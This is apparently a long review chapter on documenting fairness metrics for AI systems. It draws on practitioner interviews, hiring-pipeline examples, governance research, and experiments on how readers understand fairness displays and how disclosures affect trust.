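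For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had worked on projects in 23 countries. Eleven kept fairness requirements on shared platforms such as Google Drive or the task tracker Jira. Ten said their organisation had no official documentation of such requirements, and one of them said it was "all through communication through internal meetings". Four kept dedicated documents, such as an ethics file that a regulatory officer prepares. Some people fell into more than one group.

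The most thorough record came from a data science manager whose team designed model cards with separate results by gender, age and region. This manager was also the only participant who described using metrics to set fairness requirements. More often, participants started from discussions with colleagues and clients, or from the data, where they looked for groups with too few records and corrected the imbalance. One data scientist met the finance department to set requirements and gave the example of excluding "special abilities" as a feature. Excluding it is a judgement about which facts a company may use for or against someone, and this judgement would not appear in a document about metrics unless the author knew to look for it.

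The researchers also asked who interprets fairness requirements. Nine participants mentioned technical or domain experts, seven mentioned wider project teams (sometimes including clients), and four mentioned managers. None of these categories is specifically for the people the system makes decisions about.

The counts come from a mixed group of volunteers, several of them researchers, who were recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts. Some knew very little about fairness beforehand. One said it was the "first time I hear about fairness", and the interviewers defined the concept for those who needed it. A specialist fairness team would probably keep better records than this group.

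Large companies have such teams, but their records have gaps too. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who built recommender systems at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. They typically started a project with fairness metrics from earlier work, which one interviewee called "intuition-based", and had written more than five new ones by the end.

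About half of the participants had trouble reusing their colleagues' metrics because earlier teams had left code and comments but little explanation. Yan and colleagues call this "documentation debt". One participant said of the old code, "we are not sure whether we can use [them] directly". Code preserves a metric's formula but not the reason someone chose it, which a new team needs to judge whether the metric suits another product. Another participant thought documentation was a good idea but didn't know how specific to make it.

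Everyone in the study spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Participants had no standard procedure for deciding whose interests should come first, for example those of video creators or viewers. Fairness teams usually became involved only after a model had gone live, and most participants could choose whether to follow their advice. They generally did so if it meant removing one feature, but advice that required a lot of work led to another discussion.

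Participants were much happier with their companies' lawyers, who joined at the start and gave clear answers. This is mildly encouraging for legal documentation duties, since engineers seem to act on requirements they get early and in plain terms. But the lawyers mostly answered questions about which data a team could use. Those can be settled with a yes or no, unlike the question of whose interests a metric should protect.

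Yan and colleagues interviewed only 11 people, in 2022, who cannot represent an industry. But other research also describes the pressure of time and commercial priorities. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), by Madaio, Egede and colleagues, drew on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They struggled to choose performance metrics and to decide which groups to compare. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and business priorities favoured customers over marginalised groups.

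If a team chose its metric that way, an honest value disclosure might read, "We compared the groups that matter most to sales in our main market." Few companies would publish that sentence, but a later team at the company could learn from it that nobody had examined the other groups. One participant in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* wanted more time for fairness but accepted the company's reasoning that work on "important" metrics has more impact.

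### How assumptions get lost

Some assumptions are never documented because the people who hold them do not regard them as assumptions. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Kommiya Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) asked 22 practitioners how they recognise and record assumptions. Some thought of an assumption as a fixed starting point outside the technical work. One developer's example was that numbers can model human behaviour, without which "there's no work". Others saw assumptions as part of a particular step, such as treating an empty data field as meaning nothing.

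Most teams looked for assumptions only after something surprising happened, such as a model performing suspiciously well. They may therefore never discuss an assumption that produces the expected result. One example is the bank's belief that equal approval rates mean equal access to credit, which causes no technical fault that would prompt anyone to question it.

When practitioners did write assumptions down, they put them in change logs, requirements documents or task trackers, with no structured prompt for what to include. A few had dedicated "assumptions trackers", but one participant said these captured only a simple description of each assumption and the name of the person who had to deal with it. Teams rarely updated the record after acting on an assumption. A technical lead described rewriting assumptions several times to make them short and clear, and then forgetting the thoughts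 behind them. The editing had removed the reasoning that a later reader would need.

Numbers could obscure a judgement as well as express one. A scientist converted a model's confidence scores to "high", "medium" and "low" because users might wrongly think the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 was meaningful. The labels prevented that misunderstanding but left readers to guess what "high" meant. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that required a plan for controlling each risk. Colleagues complained that a team could propose a terrible system and still meet the requirement by writing that it would reduce the harm.

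Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues propose that practitioners record each assumption as a premise that supports a stated target. They distinguish premises about what the target means, why one action is more appropriate than another, and how the action will achieve the target. They demonstrate this on documentation for Google's language model PaLM 2, whose developers answered "No" when asked whether they gave priority to any group in hiring people to label data. That answer supports the target of inclusive hiring only if one assumes that treating no group specially is enough to make hiring inclusive.

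For the bank, whose target is equal access to credit for women and men, the premises might be:

| Kind of premise | What the bank assumes |
|---|---|
| What the target means | Women and men have equal access when the bank approves them at the same rate. |
| Why this action is appropriate | Comparing all applicants is better than comparing only those with similar incomes. |
| How the action achieves the target | If the rates become equal, women will be better able to borrow what they need. |

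Someone could challenge each row on different grounds, by rejecting the bank's idea of equal access, defending a comparison by income, or producing evidence that women are getting smaller loans. The format would help a team separate normative assumptions from technical ones, but it has no space to record who holds or disputes a premise. A team would also have to notice an assumption before it could enter it in the table.

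### When vendors and employers choose different metrics

Documentation becomes harder when several companies have each chosen part of the system. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe an employer that buys one tool to extract information from CVs and another to rank candidates, then sets its own cut-off for interviews. The first tool does not use protected characteristics, the second is designed for demographic parity, and the cut-off satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each company can claim to be fair even if the combined system discriminates.

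An invented example shows how. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job.

| Stage | Men remaining | Women remaining | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| CV tool rejects applicants with gaps in employment | 900 | 600 | "Our tool does not use sex." |
| Ranking tool makes a shortlist | 300 | 200 | "We shortlist a third of each group." |
| Employer invites people to interview | 60 | 36 | "Our ratio is 0.9, above four-fifths." |

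All three statements are true, but 6% of the men who applied get an interview, compared with 3.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. Most of the disparity comes from the CV tool, whose maker did not measure a rate. The other two companies counted only the people who reached their own stage. If every sheet gave the number of people entering and leaving its stage, the employer could use simple arithmetic to find the problem.

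Often the employer cannot get those numbers. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe several resulting problems. Testing each tool separately can miss discrimination that appears only in combination. After someone finds discrimination, nobody may be able to trace its source. The employer legally responsible for a fault may depend on a vendor to fix it. In their fictional case, midway through a contract, a vendor buys the company that made its matching model. The version in use no longer matches the fairness document the employer received. A recruiter who notices that certain groups are disappearing cannot tell whether the purchase, the model or the employer's own cut-off is the cause.

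Their recommendations divide the paperwork between the parties:

- When signing a contract, vendors should disclose which definition of fairness a tool optimises for, how it does so, and which other approaches it is incompatible with.
- Vendors should record which fairness metrics they implemented and why, and where the tool may fall short of legal standards.
- Employers, vendors and auditors should document the metric behind each component. Employers and auditors should then check whether conflicts between the metrics lead to discrimination, before launch and after updates.
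- Auditors should record which reading of ambiguous legal language the system's technical specifications rely on. One example is a requirement for "sufficiently representative" data. That could mean representative of the population, of workers in the occupation or of the people who usually apply.
- Employers and vendors should log which version of the system, and which cut-off, applied to each decision.

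The "why" in the vendors' record calls for a reason, and the auditors' entry on legal language would reveal some normative choices, since each reading of "representative" favours different people. But the recommendations do not call for recording whose values a metric reflects. They also treat job applicants mainly as people to notify. Applicants would learn which stages use automated screening and what kinds of information count, and could contest a decision, but would not learn which fairness metric was used. Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest surveying candidates about perceived fairness, which could inform a later choice of metric.

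They present these measures as starting points and have not tested them. Vendors have commercial reasons to resist, because a disclosed incompatibility could lose them a sale or come up in a lawsuit. The EU will eventually require providers of hiring systems to document their metrics in a technical file, but regulators will hold that file, and employers will receive the provider's instructions for use. Employers who want to know how two vendors' metrics interact may therefore still have to ask for the details in a contract.

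### Whether the paperwork improves governance

In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting data, models and systems, along with 22 studies of how people use such documents. They identified four ways in which documentation might improve governance. For a fairness metric, these could work as follows:

- It can inform people about a system's uses and risks. A purchaser might learn that a lender's fairness score takes no account of defaults. This depends on whether readers understand the document.
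- It can help people in different roles to work together. A fairness team that joined a project late could read why the engineers chose a metric instead of asking them to reconstruct the decision.
- It can encourage ethical deliberation. Having to write down who might be harmed by a loan could prompt a credit-risk team to consider people who cannot repay.
- It can support good practice. A required entry for group sizes would remind an analyst not to rely on a ratio from ten applicants.

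Winecoff and Bogen found that, in practice, staff often lacked the time or incentive to write documentation, different parts of an organisation communicated badly, and documentation fitted poorly into existing work. Employees who identified an ethical problem sometimes lacked the power to act on it. The interviews at recommender companies revealed several of the same obstacles. A better template would remove few of them. It could remind engineers to explain a metric, but it would not give them more time if they can spend only a tenth of their week on fairness.

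The four mechanisms also require different things of the author. Deliberation can help even if nobody reads the result, provided the author takes the question seriously. Informing outsiders requires publication, and a company that expects hostile readers may write less candidly. A single document meant both to aid deliberation and to inform outsiders may therefore do one of these badly. A bank could keep a frank internal record of its disagreements and publish a shorter version, but outsiders would then have to trust the bank's choice of what to leave out.

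Widder raises a more basic objection in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. People who work on AI ethics are accused of obstructing progress. Widder argues that some have responded by adopting automation and quantification, which their critics already respect, and that this has earned them some legitimacy. Model cards and similar documents are part of this approach, which also makes knowledge from lived experience seem less legitimate by comparison.

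Suppose a woman complains that the bank's staff questioned her honesty because of her accent, and the bank replies with a documented approval ratio of 0.95. The ratio cannot measure how staff treated her. Yet the sheet, which may be accurate and complete, gives the bank's answer an authority that her account lacks. If the bank would investigate only after someone showed a statistical disparity, the burden of proof would fall on the people with the least access to its data.

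This is a serious problem for provenance sheets, because any improvement to a metric's documentation could also make the metric look more authoritative. The bank still has reason to compare approval rates, because a woman it refuses cannot tell from her own experience whether it refuses women unusually often, and the comparison could support her complaint. The dating-app users and content creators who designed their own fairness metrics also wanted to measure some of the wrongs they had experienced.

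Widder does not reject quantification either, and proposes "humble technical practices", which are technical or quantified methods that make the limits of their own knowledge clear. The aim is to reduce the advantage that numbers have over other kinds of evidence. For the bank, this might mean:

- stating next to the ratio that it contains no information about how staff treat applicants;
- publishing complaints, with permission, in the applicants' own words instead of only as a total;
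- investigating a credible complaint even when the ratio shows no disparity;
- giving someone who has experienced the problem a say in whether the metric is relevant to it.

Only the first item is purely documentation. The others require the bank to change how it handles evidence, and a company under commercial pressure could easily adopt the statement of limits and ignore the rest. Such statements can also become boilerplate. A data scientist told Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues that the safety reports that come with language models were just "terms and conditions", and went straight to the technical documents. Readers would probably also skip a warning that a metric "may not capture all harms", but a specific complaint printed beside the score would be harder to skip.

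## Do readers understand fairness information and judge systems better with it?

A warning beside a score helps only readers who understand the score. Experiments suggest that non-experts can usually identify which group a metric shows to be worst off. They are worse at explaining what the metric measures, and poor at judging whether they understand it. The experiments tested definitions, dashboards and charts, so they are only indirect evidence about provenance sheets.

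*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha and colleagues, 2019) is the usual baseline. It used two online surveys, of 147 and 349 people, to test whether non-experts could understand demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. People with more education scored higher. The hardest rule to understand required equal false negative rates. This is mathematically the same as requiring equal true positive rates, the main metric in the bank's advance statement. A bank could therefore choose a metric for its customers' benefit that is also the one they find hardest to understand.

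In the larger survey, people's ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to their scores. People who understood a rule better also tended to dislike it more. They may have noticed what the rule leaves out, or sceptical people may read more carefully. Either way, a bank shouldn't take a lack of complaints about its metric as approval, because some of the people who don't complain may have misunderstood it.

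### What a display can change

Later studies compare ways of presenting fairness information. In *Help or Hinder?*, Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to examine rankings of students for a scholarship. Half used a system with charts of fairness metrics, while the other half saw the same students and rankings without the metrics.

| Task | Correct with metrics | Correct without |
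|---|---|---|
| Find both racial groups that a ranking favoured | 84% | 23% |
| Find the most unfair of three rankings | 83% | 40% |
| Find the ranking that most favoured white students | 97% | 81% |

The differences are large, but an answer to either of the first two questions counted as correct if it matched a metric score that only half the participants could see. The experiment shows that people can read a well-drawn metric, but it does not show that the metric makes them better judges of fairness.

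In a final task, participants combined the rankings into one that was fair and still represented the originals. On a scale where 0 is perfect parity, the rankings made with metrics averaged 0.15 and those made without them averaged 0.31. But the system with metrics also included an algorithm that produced fairer rankings when users moved a slider, so the metrics may explain only part of the difference. Some participants moved the slider to its limit and stopped there. One wrote, "Fairness threshold [of] 1 seems to do the job?" Shrestha and colleagues warn that displaying a metric can lead people to rely on it too much.

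Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, provide better evidence about design. They showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, charts explaining why a model had recommended or refused loans. In one experiment, one group had to infer from the charts how much each fact about an applicant mattered, while another group could also see the values. Comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher in the group with the values, a medium-sized effect. That group also saw slightly more bias in the model, by 0.22 standard deviations. This judgment was more accurate, since the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test.

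Another pair of charts differed in how biased they made a model look, but readers understood both almost equally well. A company could make bias less noticeable without making its charts any harder to read. The same study also measured trust.

### Finding bias in a recruitment tool

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people without technical training could find bias in a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They recruited 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers online. The system's 10,000 candidates were fictional, so the researchers could plant biases and know the right answers. For example, women had two fewer skills on average and more often had a gap in their CV.

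Participants used FairAware, a dashboard the team designed with HR experts. It scores each group on versions of demographic parity, the impact ratio, consistency and counterfactual fairness. It then combines these scores into an overall fairness score, using weights the user can adjust.

Participants first picked an attribute, such as age, and named the group that fared worst. They then adjusted the weights to fit their own idea of fairness, and finally looked for another attribute that might have contributed to the bias. The researchers tested participants' understanding with the same nine questions, most of them open-ended, after a tutorial and again after the tasks. They also recorded mental effort, time spent and how well participants thought they understood the tool.

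Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 gave wrong answers. The median score for understanding rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. This gain is small and may come partly from participants seeing the same questions twice, which the study could not rule out without a comparison group.

Understanding did not predict who found the right group. Successful participants spent longer on the task and were somewhat younger. HR employees did no better than job seekers. Verheyden and colleagues point out that the dashboard shows which groups score worst, so a user can pick one without knowing what the metrics mean. Such a user might struggle to defend the choice or weigh one metric against another.

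People's confidence was also a poor indicator of how well they understood. Their ratings of their own understanding correlated much more strongly with their familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with their test scores (0.26). An HR manager who has seen such metrics before may therefore feel confident while misunderstanding them.

The low test scores don't show that people failed to understand the individual metrics, because questions involving the overall weighted score carried 72% of the marks and those asking explicitly for metric definitions carried only 16%. The weighted score is specific to this kind of dashboard, so someone reading a sheet for one metric would not have to deal with it.

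Even specialists can get a metric's direction wrong. The paper defines the impact ratio so that values below 0.8 suggest discrimination. Its discussion then gives "a high ratio means the algorithm is fair" as an example of a mistaken belief, although that belief is broadly right under the paper's definition.

The study is mainly relevant to the entry in a provenance sheet that defines the metric. That entry should make clear whether high scores are good. The adjustable weights are also relevant to conflict between metrics. The study did not test whether participants could choose a suitable metric, or whether a dashboard works better than a plain table of the same figures. It also did not involve a real system with real consequences.

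### When people accept a gap between groups

Even if a system applies the same rule to everyone, a metric can differ between groups because the groups themselves differ. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. An example is the bank's two groups, which have base rates of 60% and 30%. Tong, Jung and colleagues studied how information about such differences changes what people call fair in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026).

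The researchers ran an online survey between November 2023 and January 2024, recruiting through a university's engineering and computer science mailing lists, student residences and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 85 remained after the researchers excluded anyone who rushed, didn't finish or answered repeated questions inconsistently. Most of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale.

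The survey described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of the 28 questions combined information about how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone with information about how much data existed for each race. Some questions left out one or both. Participants then rated three possible final models from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). In one example, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and there was three times as much data for Race A. The options were:

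- 88% accuracy for both races;
- 83% for both;
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final model. With no information about the separate models, they rated the equivalent of the 88% option highest. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, they rated the final model that kept the difference highest on average. Its rating was clearly higher than that of a final model with equal accuracy at the average of the two levels, but its lead over one with equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain.

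That preference is odd, because accuracy of 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models' figures as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that a hospital could achieve 88% for both. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Participants' choices also depended on which race had more data. When the race with more data had the more accurate model, participants showed no significant preference among the three options. When it had the less accurate model, in most comparisons they clearly favoured the option that kept the gap. A shortage of data could not explain the gap in that case, so participants may have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in that group. The paper's abstract implies almost the reverse, that people accepted gaps more readily when these matched the imbalance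 in the data, but the detailed results and discussion do not support this.

The significance levels are also approximate. The team used a test designed for ratings from separate groups of people, but every participant rated all three options.

These results concern a sheet's entries on limitations and values. Readers of a bank's sheet might object to an accuracy gap if they learn that the bank had little data on women, but accept the same gap if they believe that women's repayment is harder to predict. This gives the bank an incentive to choose the explanation that sounds more innocent, so the sheet should include evidence for its explanation. Even if the explanation is true, whether the gap is acceptable is still a value judgement.

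The experiment varied accuracy rather than base rates because the researchers thought base rates would confuse people. It did not test demographic parity in decisions such as loans, and its results provide little evidence about how patients or the general public would respond.

### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, went further and measured people's decisions. They recruited 48 Americans without relevant expertise, split equally among black men, black women, white men and white women. Participants read profiles of prisoners and granted or denied parole. The team built the profiles from the COMPAS data but rebalanced them so that criminal history and reoffending no longer differed by race or sex.

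Every participant worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- alone, for 8 decisions;
- with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, for 16;
- with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias, for 32.

The chart showed how much more often the AI's recommendations to deny parole were correct for one racial group than for the other, a measure of predictive parity. It also showed how much each fact in the profile contributed to the bias. The AI was fictitious, and the team balanced its recommendations so that half were right and used random numbers for the bias.

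Daish and colleagues measured fairness by how much each participant's accuracy, denial rates and error rates differed between black and white prisoners, and between men and women, ignoring which group had the higher figure. Most of these gaps were significantly smaller when people used the chart than when they worked alone, and the team concluded that fairness explanations reduce bias.

That conclusion is probably wrong, because the conditions had different numbers of decisions. Someone who judges four black and four white prisoners will often do better on one group by luck, and this luck evens out over more decisions. The "expected by chance" row below is calculated here for a person who is right 60% of the time whatever the prisoner's race or sex.

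| | Alone (8 decisions) | AI advice (16) | AI advice and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

An unbiased person would have produced gaps at least as large as those the team observed, so the fall from 26.6 to 11.1 points is not evidence that the chart changed anyone's behaviour. The team says it ran a simulation before the study and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. Chance would also explain why the gap between the sexes shrank just as much even though the chart dealt only with race, a result that puzzled the researchers.

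The other main improvement, in the share of parole denials that were correct, is also doubtful. That share rose from 45% for people working alone to 53% with AI advice and 63% with the chart. But half the prisoners had reoffended, and people working alone made the right decision 60% of the time, so more than half of their denials, taken together, must have been correct. The 45% average may include scores of zero for people who denied parole to nobody, which is more likely in 8 decisions than in 32. A sheet for this metric would need a rule for such cases, just as the approval ratio needs one for a bank that approves nobody.

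Participants correctly identified the amount of bias on the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The team calls this a high degree of understanding, which seems too strong because more than a third of the answers were wrong. Usability fell significantly with the chart, although making 32 decisions may have been tiresome in itself.

The study is relevant to a sheet's limitations entry because the chart warns people of a known disparity when they are making a decision. It did not test whether people can use such a warning to tell good advice from bad, because the random figures contained no information about the advice. It also did not include parole professionals, a working AI, a statement of values or a choice between metrics. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the main question.

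### Lessons for the design of a sheet

The best evidence on document length comes from Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*. They gave 235 people (AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public) either a short card or a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system, and asked them to write an email supporting or opposing it. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This suggests that the shorter document helped people use what they read, but not necessarily that it improved their judgement, since someone can argue well for a harmful system.

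The table separates lessons with experimental support from those that are only suggestions. None of the experiments behind them tested a provenance sheet.

| Lesson | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Put a short summary at the top | Bogucka and colleagues' comparison of card and report | Supported, for impact assessments |
| Print the important values instead of leaving readers to infer them | Kaufman and colleagues' charts with and without values | Supported, for explanations of decisions |
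| Write "3 out of 10" instead of "30%" | Earlier research on communicating risk, cited by Bogucka and colleagues | Supported, for readers who find numbers difficult |
| Test readers' understanding instead of asking whether they understood | Weak or no match between self-ratings and scores in three studies | Supported |
| Add detail in layers for different readers | Differences between HR employees and job seekers | Suggestion |
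| Keep definitions in view | Requests from FairAware users | Suggestion |
| Put the main limitation beside the score | Over-reliance on metrics in the scholarship study | Suggestion |
| Explain what may have caused a gap, with evidence | The cancer survey | Suggestion |

Users of FairAware differed in what they found helpful, which supports presenting fairness information in layers. Eleven of the 35 job seekers, but only three of the 35 HR employees, named the page for adjusting weights as the most helpful. Some participants found that page confusing because they did not yet understand the basic scores. Sixteen job seekers and two HR employees reported feeling overwhelmed, though these figures do not add up to the paper's total of 22. Participants who found the summary page most helpful scored 58% on the test of understanding, compared with 39% for everyone else, but they may have liked the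 page because they already understood it. Evaluation Cards similarly offer technical and plain-language views for different readers.

For the bank, the top layer might read: "Last year we approved 30 out of every 100 women and 30 out of every 100 men who applied for a loan. These figures do not show whether the borrowers could afford their loans." A second layer could give the formula, the groups and the reason for choosing the metric, and a third could contain the full results and the record of who disagreed.

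Keeping definitions in view may help readers less than they expect. Of the 70 FairAware users, 28 named the page of explanations among the tool's most helpful parts, but they scored no better than the rest. Verheyden and colleagues therefore propose adding short quiz questions to the tool. The bank could ask, "If we had lent to ten women who would default instead of ten who would repay, would this score rise, fall or stay the same?" A reader who knows that it would stay the same has understood the metric's main limitation, which is that it ignores whether borrowers repay.

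Verheyden and colleagues also suggest giving more weight in consultations to people who show that they understand the metrics. This could stop people who confidently misread a metric from steering the group, but it could also give less say to the people a consultation is meant to reach, because Saha and colleagues found that comprehension depends partly on education. A refused applicant may fail a quiz about approval ratios and still be right that the bank's loans are unaffordable. The bank would do better to use wrong answers to find which parts of the sheet need rewriting.

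## Does disclosing metrics and values change trust?

Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment on whether documenting a single AI metric, or stating the values behind it, changes people's trust. The available evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from studies of labels, scores and explanations for AI systems. The closest test of a value disclosure involved a fictional scientist's talk about a chemical in plastics.

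### Higher trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust in a model warranted when the model's own trustworthiness causes it. A bank could probably get customers to trust its credit model more by redesigning its website, but that added trust would be unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. The paper proposes a test that measures people's trust before and after the model is made better or worse. The more their trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted. Distrust can also be warranted, so a provenance sheet is working if it leads people to distrust a bad model.

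Jacovi and colleagues add two conditions for trust that simple surveys often miss. Trust has to concern a specific promise, since a borrower may trust a bank to keep data private but not to treat women and men equally. The person trusting must also have something at risk. Someone who will never apply for a loan has nothing to lose if the model is unfair, so their rating is weak evidence of trust.

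Advocates of documentation tend to promise trust without saying which kind. Arnold and colleagues put "increasing trust" in the title of their 2019 proposal for factsheets about AI services. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) write that transparency about a model's biases and limits "cultivates trust among users". They also want users to make informed decisions, but being informed could reduce users' trust. A customer who learns from the documentation that a bank's approval ratio ignores defaults may reasonably trust the bank less.

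Labels can raise people's trust in AI fairly easily. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people about six imagined uses of AI, including music recommendations and loan approval. A certification label raised trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green trustworthiness label. People trusted products with green labels most and those with red labels least, and they rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones.

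Neither study can show that the trust was warranted, because there was no working AI behind the labels. Pfeuffer paired products and colours at random and did not tell participants what criteria a product had to meet to get a green light. However, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites other studies in which labels had no effect on trust.

A label is also a poor substitute for a provenance sheet. Scharowski and colleagues favour labels because they think ordinary users probably can't judge an AI system from its technical documentation. But they also report that "fairness" is hard to put on a label because its meaning is ambiguous. A green light for fairness would hide which definition was chosen. Readers would also want to know who awarded it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which credibility strongly affected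 whether people trusted an AI label. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves.

### "Trust junk"

Accurate information can raise trust in a model that deserves none. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam required to practise law. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, ignoring grades, class rank and all other information.

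The model is 93.7% accurate on records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, but predicting that everybody will pass would be 94.8% accurate. The two differ only in their predictions for Black men, so the model's lower accuracy means that most of its predictions of failure were wrong.

The researchers recruited 83 people online and divided them at random into three groups. Everyone saw the same eight candidates and the same predictions, and said whether each candidate would pass. The groups differed in how much else they saw:

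- The "Baseline" group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
- The "Model" group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The "Everything" group (28 people) saw all of this, charts of how the candidate compared with others, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

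All the added information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair, and some of it hid the problem. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so readers could see Black men who had passed without realising that the model would have failed all of them.

| | Baseline | Model | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
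| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Agreement that the model is fair across race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People in the Everything group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also followed the model more often when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%) and were more satisfied with the explanation. The model was the same for every group, so the extra trust can't have come from its quality and was unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

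The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust. Correll and colleagues asked four fairness questions, about race, gender, overall bias and ethics, and only the answers about race differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.035). With four questions, one result of this size could easily be luck. But the written comments also suggest a difference, since 12 of the 28 people in the Baseline group noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias." Only three of the 83 people partly worked out what the model used, and none got it fully right.

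The experiment gives a reason to avoid padding in a provenance sheet. Numbers can make a system seem more authoritative regardless of what they measure. A bank could fill several pages with the size of its dataset, the qualifications of its analysts and charts of its applicants, and readers might trust the system more for that reason alone.

The study doesn't show that relevant information would have the same effect. The researchers left out anything that would have exposed the model as unfair. The single line "Predicted to pass: 0% of Black men, 100% of everyone else" would have been enough. A sheet with a badly chosen metric could still have obscured the problem. Comparing women with men, for instance, would have shown a much smaller gap, because the model passed every man who wasn't Black. The study also had no fair model for comparison, so it can't show whether any of the explanations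 would have helped people tell a good model from a bad one.

### Accuracy scores that people used well

The study that comes closest to testing the disclosure of a metric had a more hopeful result. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or hand the case to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score for each. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had high scores.

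People who saw the scores picked bad systems less often, but the scores did not significantly change how often people used AI. We calculated the number of correct decisions in the table from the study's payments.

| Bad systems among the ten | Extra correct decisions out of ten with scores | Share of high scores that belonged to bad systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 in 8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2 in 6 |
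| 9 | 0.3 (not significant) | 3 in 4 |

This is some evidence of warranted trust, because people moved away from systems that were worse. The last column suggests that the benefit faded because a high score was little help when most of the high scores belonged to bad systems. The same would apply to a bank's approval ratio if many unfair models could get a good ratio.

A separate group of 30 people could identify the only good system in their pool with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although the system was far more accurate than people usually are at these tasks. More disclosure won't necessarily make people use a system, even a good one.

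Participants in the study by Erlei and colleagues learned after every decision whether it had been right, whereas someone who is refused a loan rarely finds out whether the refusal was a mistake. The study also tested an accuracy score, which almost everyone wants to be high, rather than a fairness metric or a reason for choosing one.

### Model cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding detailed model cards changed downloads, but they did not measure trust. They took 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words. The team then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

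Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29% (margin of error 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, close to the 2.4% rise in their comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is not very convincing, because they posted the two batches one week apart in November 2022, so the three weeks after each included the holiday, as did the same period for the comparison models. The small number of models better explains the difference and also makes the 29% figure uncertain.

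Even a reliable increase would be weak evidence about trust, for several reasons:

- A card with clear instructions can make a model easier to find and use without changing anyone's opinion of it.
- People may download a model because they want to test it, which can be a sign of doubt.
- A download count doesn't show what the model was for, or whether it worked.
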